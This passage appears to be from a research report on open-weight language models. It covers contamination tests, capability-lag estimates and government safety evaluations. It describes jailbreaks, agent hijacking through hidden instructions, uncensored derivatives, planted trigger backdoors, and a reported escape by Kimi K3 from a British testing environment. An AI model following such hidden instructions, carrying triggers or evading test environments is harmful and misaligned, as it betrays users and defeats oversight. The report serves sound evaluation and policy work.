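Some methods are designed specifically to detect contamination. One tests whether the model can complete a benchmark question from its opening words. Another tests whether it can pick the original wording from among paraphrases. A third, CDD, checks whether the model's repeated answers to the same question are suspiciously alike. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, the first two had an average AUC of 0.49 and CDD had 0.52, so they did about as well as guessing. That average covers all types of text, and CDD did somewhat better on the largest models' midtraining data. Even so, if one of these methods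 finds no contamination, that is very weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated.

Testing a whole benchmark is easier than testing one question, because small differences add up. Suppose a tester has 500 benchmark questions and 500 new ones of the same kind, and the test's AUC is only 0.55. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two group averages would differ by almost three standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. But small differences in style add up too, so if the new questions are slightly longer or harder, the test could indicate contamination where there is none. A tester therefore needs new questions that closely match the old ones.

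### Estimating the mix of data

The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, comes with the weights and contains some information about data proportions. Many tokenizers come from a program that starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text. The order of the joins shows which pairs were more common. If aᵢ is language *i*'s share of the sample and fᵢ(p) is how often pair *p* occurs in that language, then choosing *p* over *q* implies

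Σ aᵢ fᵢ(p) ≥ Σ aᵢ fᵢ(q).

With reference texts in each language and thousands of such inequalities, an outsider can narrow down the shares.

These shares describe the sample used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the model's training data. A developer can reuse an old tokenizer, or change the proportions after training a new one, as LLM-jp's developers did after trials on small models. Outsiders can measure the error only if the developer publishes the real proportions, which would make the estimate unnecessary.

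An outsider could also have the model generate many texts without a prompt and sort them by language and subject. This is more informative for a model that has only been pretrained, because post-training changes what a model writes. Qwen3.8-27B is available only in post-trained form, so its outputs are a poor guide to its pretraining data.

### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

In January 2026, a weight comparison led to a false accusation against Upstage, a South Korean company that had built Solar Open 100B for a government project requiring developers to train their models from scratch. Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that the model was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He cited a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through each layer.

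LayerNorm weights are mostly positive, so the cosine similarity between two models' weights is high even when the models are unrelated. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises and the other falls. Subtracting each list's average before computing the cosine similarity gives the correlation, which is −1.

Upstage replied the next day. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government in a session streamed on YouTube, according to Digital Today. Kim argued that any two language models would have similar LayerNorm weights and that these made up only about 0.0004% of the model. Solar's tokenizer shared only 41% of its vocabulary with the other model's, and Kim said related tokenizers usually share more than 70%. Kim also said the remaining 99.9996% of the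 model was completely different, but the LayerNorm comparison doesn't show this because it didn't cover those weights.

Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before checking further, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* found a correlation of about 0.01 between Solar and GLM, compared with almost 1 between GLM and a known fine-tune of it. Microsoft's unrelated Phi has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with both Solar and GLM. The reanalysis removes the evidence for copying, but it covers only LayerNorm weights, so it doesn't prove that Solar is independent of GLM. Upstage's training records are better evidence of independence.

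A 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE ended less clearly. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and compared the resulting curves across models. Pangu's curves had a correlation of 0.927 with those of Qwen2.5-14B, while most pairs of models were between 0.3 and 0.7. Some models within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9. Huawei's laboratory denied that the model was "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The correlation is a good reason to investigate, but twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated models would score that high.

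### Which disclosures inference can replace

When a model has no base-model tag, researchers can often infer which model it was derived from, as long as the base model's weights are public and nobody has disguised the derivative. They can also recover the proportions of some merges. This could fill many gaps in the hub's records, because most repositories are derivatives or copies. However, tracing a model's lineage doesn't show how the first model in it was trained.

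For that first model, inference recovers very little. The weights show the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens, so outsiders can't calculate training compute from them. Membership tests can suggest that a model was trained on a particular set of questions, but they can't produce a list of sources or show how the developer filtered them. They are especially poor at showing that something was absent. If a developer says it removed hazardous biology papers, a negative result from a test that is barely more accurate than guessing doesn't confirm this. To check the claim, outsiders would need the data or an auditor with access to it.

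## Estimating capability progress from incomplete records

A single benchmark can track AI progress for only a few years, because early models all score near zero and later ones score near the maximum. Analysts who want a longer trend have to combine benchmarks, although most models have scores on only a few of them. Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index (ECI), which places language models on one scale.

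### How the index joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Four-fifths of the possible combinations of model and benchmark had no score. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

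A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point. The index applies this formula to the average score on a whole benchmark, whereas *tinyBenchmarks* used a similar one for individual questions.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. If one model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and another scores 39% on WeirdML, the formula gives capabilities of about 150 and 140, which puts the first model about 10 points ahead even though the two have no test in common. This comparison is possible only because other models have scores on both tests, which the software uses to estimate how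 the tests compare.

A single score gives an imprecise estimate of a model's capability, especially on a benchmark with a shallow slope. Near the middle of the range, an error of five percentage points shifts the estimate by 2.5 points on WeirdML and by about 1 point on ARC-AGI. Epoch therefore includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. In November 2026 it adopted a Bayesian version of the method, which gives each model a range of plausible capabilities as well as a single figure (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*).

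A model's score on Epoch AI's index can change after the model's release, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds data. An early Epoch AI estimate put the gap between open and closed models at about 7 points and compared it to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In later data, o3 and GPT-5 are less than 3 points apart.

### Reading a lag from the scores

To calculate how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones, an analyst finds when a closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

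The estimated lag for a single model can depend on a tiny difference in score. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026 and scored 149.94, just below the 150 of GPT-5, which was then eight months old. If GLM-5.1 had scored 0.1 points more, GPT-5 would no longer have counted as a match, and the lag could have been about three months shorter. Epoch's 90% interval for GLM-5.1 ran from 147.6 to 157.1, which is too wide to show which lag is right. An average over several models is more reliable.

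An open model can lag by only a few months and still score well below the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the same rule to Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

### Comparing the estimates

Hugging Face's autumn report used a composite ranking by AI World to estimate that open models trail closed models by two to five months, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). The estimate compares leading open models with closed models that had reached similar scores. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points.

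Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. At any given moment, the horizon of the leading closed models was 1.74 times that of the leading open ones. Closed models doubled their horizon every 5.5 months, so the lag is

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

Mozilla calculates a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models, which would let them catch up with closed models in about 11 months if both groups' growth rates held. Mozilla calls the calculation a simplified reproduction, and the growth rates look fragile.

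| Estimate | Models | Measure | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, November 2026 | Leading open models and closed models with similar scores | AI World's composite ranking | Time between similar scores | 2 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Most capable open and closed models since January 2026 | Capabilities Index | Average lag | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models tested by METR | Time horizon | Difference between fitted trends | 4.4 months |
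| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Artificial Analysis's index | First closed model to match the score | 3.4 months |

Epoch AI's two figures, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months, don't fit together well. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes about seven months. Epoch also compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The simple rule for reading a lag also gives more than four months for several of the leading open models of the period. Kimi K2.5, for example, was at least 5.7 months behind. Epoch may match models or average over time differently.

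According to Mozilla, the gap on Epoch's index had narrowed to five points, or about four months, by 1 September 2026. Four months is a reasonable estimate for that date but probably too short for the first half of the year.

The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model, and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by as much as 14. Although most leading open-weight models are Chinese, this average doesn't contradict the four-month estimate, because it covers a longer period and includes China's closed models.

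The general estimates compare many of the same models and mostly rely on public benchmarks, so they are not fully independent. Their agreement is good evidence that the lag on those tests was a matter of months, but the same errors could affect them all.

### The best tested model and the best existing model

A trend line through the highest scores tracks the best tested models. If a better model exists but has no score, the line is too low. The size of this error depends on how many models have been tested and how the testers chose them.

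Suppose developers release 1,000 models whose true capabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 index points, and testers pick some at random to test. The table shows how far, on average, the best tested model would be below the best of the 1,000. The last column converts this shortfall into months of progress at 14 points a year.

| Models tested | Average shortfall in points | Equivalent in months |
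|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 7.3 |

Testing only ten models produces an error larger than any lag in the previous table. The error can also distort the estimated rate of progress. If the number of releases grows from 100 to 1,000 and testers still pick ten at random, the shortfall grows from 4.8 to 8.5 points, so the trend understates progress by almost four points.

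Testers do not choose at random, however. If they pick the ten models with the best reputations, and the correlation between reputation and capability is 0.9, the average shortfall is less than one point. If the correlation is 0.2, roughly what Kadasi and colleagues found between downloads and performance among sentiment models, the shortfall is still about 6 points, or five months. A few tests are enough when testers have good information about which models are strong.

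Luck can also make a trend too high. If five models are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be 2.3 points too high on average. Lambert and Brand's chart of ratings from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) shows the highest rating so far among each region's open models, so the line never falls. An inflated rating therefore keeps the line too high until another model passes it.

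The lag between open and closed models looks longer when a strong open model is missing from the data, and shorter when a strong closed model is missing. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* plotted lags from Epoch's index without GLM-5.2, because Epoch had not yet scored it. Companies also keep some of their best closed models private. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) published data on Anthropic's progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The data included three internal models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Published lags compare models that people can use, so they understate how far open models are behind the best ones in existence.

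A trend through the best models can also combine several companies' histories. Epoch finds that progress sped up from 6 points a year among earlier models to 14 after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) argues that this was mainly OpenAI's acceleration, and that Anthropic's came only in late 2025. The combined trend shows only one acceleration because OpenAI led at first and Anthropic took the lead later.

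Random variation can produce apparent accelerations too. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which progress was steady, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data, they found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in 2024, and other evidence, including METR's time horizons, supports this finding. Without such support, a change in the slope of the index would be weak evidence that progress had sped up.

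### Contaminated scores

If memorised answers raise a model's score from 60% to 68% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, its estimated capability rises by 1.7 index points, equivalent to about six weeks of progress. With a slope of 0.08, it rises by 4.4 points, or nearly four months. If only one of ten equally weighted benchmarks is contaminated, the overall score rises by about a tenth as much.

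Contamination changes the estimated lag between open and closed models only if it affects the two groups differently. Even if it affects both equally, it can make progress look faster than it is when newer models have seen more of the test questions than older ones.

*How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on the private benchmarks. If the same ratio applied to Epoch's estimate, a four-month lag would become nearly eight months.

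Contamination is only one possible explanation. Developers of open models may train more heavily on the skills that well-known benchmarks test, without having seen the questions. The private tests may also cover different skills. Some testers use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep their questions, and a host that runs a model badly can lower the model's score. The people who run WeirdML, who also wrote the comparison, say that they, METR and Epoch choose their hosts carefully.

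Mozilla's estimate gives reason to doubt the factor of two. METR's time horizons are among the private measures, yet Mozilla's fit to them gives a lag of 4.4 months, close to Epoch's average. The private tests are good evidence that public scores can make open models look better than they are, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Missing figures for training compute

To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power, Ho and colleagues assumed that

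C = k ln(F) + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the data and algorithms. When b rises, a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability.

To estimate k, the researchers needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe, and the compute used for each. Only Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models each, had enough data. The average k was 0.168 on the paper's original scale, on which GPT-5 scores about 2.65. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

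Estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year. The central estimate is 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. The headline figure of 6 depends on twelve models from one company. More model families with published token counts would help narrow the range.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that efficiency improved about threefold a year by dividing the fall in hardware prices out of the cost trend for open-weight models. They used open models because any company can host them, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of running them. Their figure is for running models rather than training them, so it doesn't have to match the estimate from Ho and colleagues.

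Errors in training compute figures lead directly to errors in estimates of training efficiency. In the data from Ho and colleagues, the capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year. At k = 0.168, developers would need 26 times as much compute each year to achieve that gain with no change in methods. Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable models has actually grown 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Dividing 26 by 4.3 gives an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year.

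If outsiders overestimated the compute of the newest model in a two-year series by a factor of three, compute would really have grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year, and the efficiency gain would be almost 11 instead of six. Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would not change the estimated efficiency gain, because it depends only on growth.

An error of this size is realistic. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable models available at the time. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

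In backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess that training Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov now suspects that training used about half as many processors as previously assumed, at a different numerical precision. Nesov adds that the statement covers "most" of the year's models, so Anthropic's largest may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

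Some outside estimates of training compute are too high, but others fit what developers have said. Willison (2025) reports that Anthropic corrected a writer who had suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with 10²⁶ operations. Epoch's data lists the model at 3.3 × 10²⁵, which fits the correction. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, when a developer doesn't report compute, Epoch prefers to count the operations, because estimating from the hardware usually requires more assumptions.

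Even for an open-weight model, Epoch can't count the operations used in training without knowing the number of training tokens, and its data has no compute figure for GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.6. For closed models, it often doesn't know the architecture either. According to Our World in Data, about half of Epoch's 1,102 notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The compute trend, like the capability trend, therefore depends on which models have records.

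Comparisons between individual models can be especially misleading. Epoch gives xAI's Grok 4 a "speculative" estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 120 times its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2, but Grok 4 scores only one point higher on the index. DeepSeek may have had much better methods by the time it released its model five months later, or it may have benefited from other models' outputs, whose compute the estimate leaves out. The figure for Grok 4 may also be wrong. The available records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

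### When untested models matter

A few well-tested models mostly determine the overall frontier, so the millions of models without scores have little effect on estimates of it. Training a leading model is expensive, and its developer has a strong incentive to publicise it. Testers then give it priority, so a strong release like GLM-5.2 is more likely to be missing from the records for a few weeks than permanently. A community fine-tune of a small model is very unlikely to overtake the best general models.

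Broad findings about the frontier can also hold under a different index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, mainly uses Epoch's index. The direction of its results on capability gaps stayed the same when it used Arena's ratings or Artificial Analysis's index instead.

The reply is much weaker for small models. An Epoch AI staff member, discussing *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index ECI*, said that Epoch prioritises leading models and that its coverage of smaller ones is "spottier". The rule requiring four scores between 10% and 90% can also exclude a small model whose only results are failures on hard tests. Small models receive most of the downloads on Hugging Face, but their popularity is a poor guide to their ability, so testers are more likely to miss the best ones. Measuring how quickly models that run on a phone are improving requires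 a separate trend, based on a wider sample of small models.

Narrow skills are a problem because the index reduces each model to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives a more extreme example. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles but close to chance on GPQA's science questions, and many models do the reverse. No single ranking can fit both results, so the paper uses four scales.

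An open model can lead in one skill while trailing overall. GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in a test of designing web pages from a single prompt, according to 凤凰网科技. A derivative trained for one purpose could have an even larger gap between its score in that skill and its general score. If its score in one of 20 equally weighted skills rose by 20 index points and the others stayed the same, its average would rise by one point, well within the index's usual margin of error.

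The same is true of dangerous specialities such as hacking or designing pathogens. For these, the relevant measure is the ability of the most capable model that anyone can download, including derivatives that few people use. Epoch's hacking index is better suited to this than its general one, but it too covers only models that somebody has tested. Nobody knows how often a specialised derivative surpasses the leading open models at a dangerous task, so tests of the leading models give only a lower bound on what a person could do with an open-weight model.

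## Safety tests of open-weight models and their derivatives

Since September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have published test results for at least nine open-weight models. The nine come from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and OpenAI. None is a community derivative, although most repositories on Hugging Face are derivatives or copies.

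### Government tests of the leading models

CAISI first compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents running on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment.

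Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better on hijacking. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), publicly known attacks never succeeded against it. It also refused most of 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks in which it worked as an agent to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Its refusals seem to depend on whether the user admits to bad intentions. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though CAISI measured only whether it complied and in how much detail, so some of the answers may have been wrong. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or refusals.

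UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), and AISI tested its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in December. Hacking ability rose between the two releases, as the table shows. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The simulated company networks are called cyber ranges.

| Model and release | ExploitBench score | Attack on a simulated network | Refusals during hacking tasks |
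|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 24% | Step 11 of 32 on average | None on ten exploit tasks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 32% | Step 17 of 32 on average, complete in 1 of 10 attempts | Safeguards did not prevent attempts |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Not reported | Complete in 3 of 10 attempts on a newer network | None |

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the newer network has stronger security. Claude Mythos 5, a closed model to which Anthropic restricts access, completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Neither model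 completed AISI's hardest range, and the ranges had no human defenders, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's index gives a similar lag of six to seven months. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The institute did little to optimize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

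### Objections to the tests

Eric Hartford, a developer who makes models without safeguards, replied angrily to CAISI's first report in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He calls the evaluation a political attack and objects that CAISI left out other open models and used private benchmarks that nobody else can check. He also accuses CAISI of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's online service, which sends data to China, and running the weights locally, which doesn't.

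The complaint about politics has some basis, since the US commerce secretary presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates". But Hartford is wrong that CAISI made no comparison with an open model, because one of the four American models was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The headline figures are hard to interpret, as he says, because they compare DeepSeek with the American models as a group and so don't separate the effect of open weights from that of DeepSeek's limited safety training.

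Outsiders can't repeat tests that use private benchmarks, but keeping the questions private guards against contamination. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose itself, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind, using nine benchmarks, two of them private, that CAISI had committed to before seeing the results. A second tester can also check results without the questions being published. CAISI and AISI both found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were close to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, although in AISI's tests of longer attacks it was nearer the older Opus 4.5.

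### Models advertised as having no safeguards

CAISI tested no versions with safeguards removed, and describes its results on refusals as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2. Such versions are common. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 55 keywords and the complete output of 15 prolific uploaders. An AI model then sorted 17,727 candidates and kept 12,360:

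| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original models with safeguards intentionally removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed or converted copies | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |

The total is roughly half a percent of the hub. This is probably an undercount, because a keyword search misses models whose uploaders don't say what they did. Uploaders published about 89 originals a month until a tool automated the process in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

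*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found a similar number by a different method. The researchers started with models and datasets known to lack safeguards, linked them to others through records of base models and training data, and used software to infer which of those also lacked safeguards. Of 17,104 language models, the software identified 11,598 as lacking safeguards. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 of these, and all produced harmful content, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3.5%.

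The two totals count different things, so they don't show a trend. Lin and colleagues include models that never had safeguards. Their most downloaded example, with more than 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained model that Mistral released without any moderation. 10a Labs counts only models that someone changed on purpose and copies of those models.

### Why a base model's result does not carry over

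A model's refusals depend on the same weights that fine-tuning changes. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the new examples, and unless some of them are refusals, it does not reward the model for continuing to refuse. A harmless dataset can therefore weaken safeguards unintentionally. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on film reviews, school mathematics and news articles, using harmful requests from four collections. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models less safe, and the paper compared methods of preventing this.

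How often this happens to models on public hubs is less clear. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines nine models from the Llama-3.2-1B lineage and five from Qwen3-1.7B, using the developers' own assistant versions for comparison. The researchers favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some that people had trained on harmful data or modified to stop refusing, so an average over those 14 would not estimate the risk from a typical fine-tune.

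The change in safety is also hard to measure, because the answers are usually judged by another model, called a guard, which may react to changes in style that fine-tuning can cause. Suppose the guard flags 4% of answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 10% afterwards, but the share of answers to harmless requests that it flags also rises, from 1% to 5%. Much of the apparent loss of safety could then come from the guard. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of fine-tuning in several languages, therefore recommends using the same guard to score answers to harmless prompts. It also recommends repeating the safety test in every language the model will serve, including those absent from the new training data. In the study, fine-tuning a model on 1,800 examples took about 78 minutes on a laptop, so one person can produce new versions faster than an institute can test them.

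Fine-tuning can change a model's abilities as well as how often it refuses requests. A derivative trained on hacking exercises might refuse as often as its base model but be more dangerous when it complies. Quantization can also change a model's answers. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 and confirmed that it reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks, but those benchmarks test science and mathematics, not whether the 8-bit version refuses the same requests as the original.

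A test of the base model gives a lower bound on what a skilled person could do with the model and its derivatives, but it doesn't show which requests a derivative will refuse.

### What missing training information adds

Moonshot said it removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do, but outsiders can't check this without the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's own exploit test, compared with 81% for the released version and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and AISI later tested how much ability remained. Because Kimi K3.1 Pro was built on Kimi K3, it may also have kept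 hacking knowledge from the older model's undisclosed training data.

Hidden behaviours are harder to test for. A developer, or someone who plants text in the training data, could make a model behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt, and then, for example, write insecure code. An ordinary safety test would almost never include the phrase, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases. Someone with the training data could at least search it for suspicious examples.

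Hartford notes that CAISI found no evidence of such behaviour in DeepSeek's models. He suggests that doubters run the weights on their own computer and watch the network traffic, which would show that no data leaves the machine. Watching traffic is a good test for spyware in the software, but a hidden behaviour would appear in the model's answers or in the actions of an agent that already has permission to use the network. He also describes DeepSeek's work as auditable and reproducible from scratch, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index found that DeepSeek had released neither R1's training code nor enough detail to replicate its data.

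Missing lineage information makes it hard to warn users about a known flaw. If testers discovered a dangerous trigger in a base model, the hub could notify the owners of derivatives tagged with that base, but most models have no base-model tag. A flaw can also pass to a distilled model whose developer doesn't name the teacher model, which is part of what Chae and colleagues call the "hidden heritage problem".

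Training information can also help find unsafe models. Lin and colleagues describe a Mistral derivative whose page did not indicate whether it had safeguards. Its metadata listed a training dataset known to contain harmful content, and when the researchers tested the model, it produced harmful answers about 93% of the time. Their method would have had much less information to use if the uploader had not named the dataset and the base model.

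### Harms that have happened and harms that could

People already build services on models without safeguards. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that used them, including services for writing malicious code and for sexual role-play, some of it involving children. They also found 32 related listings on three underground forums. 10a Labs identified 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each, so many probably have few users. The counts show intent and availability, but not how many people the projects have harmed or whether the offenders could have used another tool.

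Government testers have also shown in simulations that open models can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone gives them initial access and directs them to attack. In August, a US security company reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government testing environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI have done similar things, so the problem isn't specific to open-weight models.

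The tests described here provide no example of three possible harms: an open-weight model attacking a well-defended company on its own, someone making a pathogen with such a model's help, or a popular release containing a planted trigger. They do give reason to take the first more seriously than a year ago.

### What hubs do now

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware, but these scans can't detect what a model has learned to do. Publishers can gate a model, so that users have to accept terms or request access before downloading it. Gating works only until someone with access uploads a copy elsewhere.

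Lin and colleagues say that uploading models without safeguards violates Hugging Face's content policy, but that the company intervenes only when users report them. By then, copies often exist. The originals in the 10a Labs count had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, usually on other people's accounts. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had spread to five other platforms.

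10a Labs concludes that removing the original version of a model does little to make the model unavailable. Removing the accounts that upload compressed copies may be more effective, since 10a Labs found that three accounts had uploaded 52% of them. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. But removing such accounts would help only temporarily if the originals stayed online, because converting them again takes little work.

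### Proposals for hub-level rules

Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" for open-weight models. It would list the models that a new one was built from or whose outputs it was trained on, explain where its refusals came from, and report safety tests in enough detail for others to use. Hubs already have a field for the base model, so the main changes would be to require uploaders to disclose lineage and to include teacher models. Uploaders could still lie, though a hub could catch some false claims about base models by comparing weights.

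They also want licences that are written for AI models and include rules on acceptable use. Qwen's usage policy, for example, restricts what people may do with its models, but most of those models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights to use them. Their model cards don't mention the policy. A clearer licence would help a developer act against a company that breaks the rules, but it would do little against an anonymous user running the model at home.

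A documentation rule could apply to every model or only to popular ones. Chae and colleagues want a baseline regardless of popularity. The argument for a popularity threshold is that it would cover most use with little work. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads. Downloads are less concentrated in Hugging Face's 2026 figures, but few models would need documentation even so.

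A threshold based on each repository's downloads could miss a widely used model, because copies divide its users among many pages. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models without safeguards. A hub would need to add up the downloads of a model and its copies, which again requires reliable lineage fields. Even then, the rule would miss a dangerous model with few users. A sensible policy would require lineage from every uploader, since an honest one can supply it in a minute, and require full documentation and safety tests only for models above the threshold.

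Hubs could also display shared safety results, as Hugging Face's Community Evals already does for benchmark scores. A derivative's page could link to tests of its base model, with a clear warning that nobody has tested the derivative itself. Shared results would have little value if model owners could hide the ones they disliked.

### Easier to examine, impossible to recall

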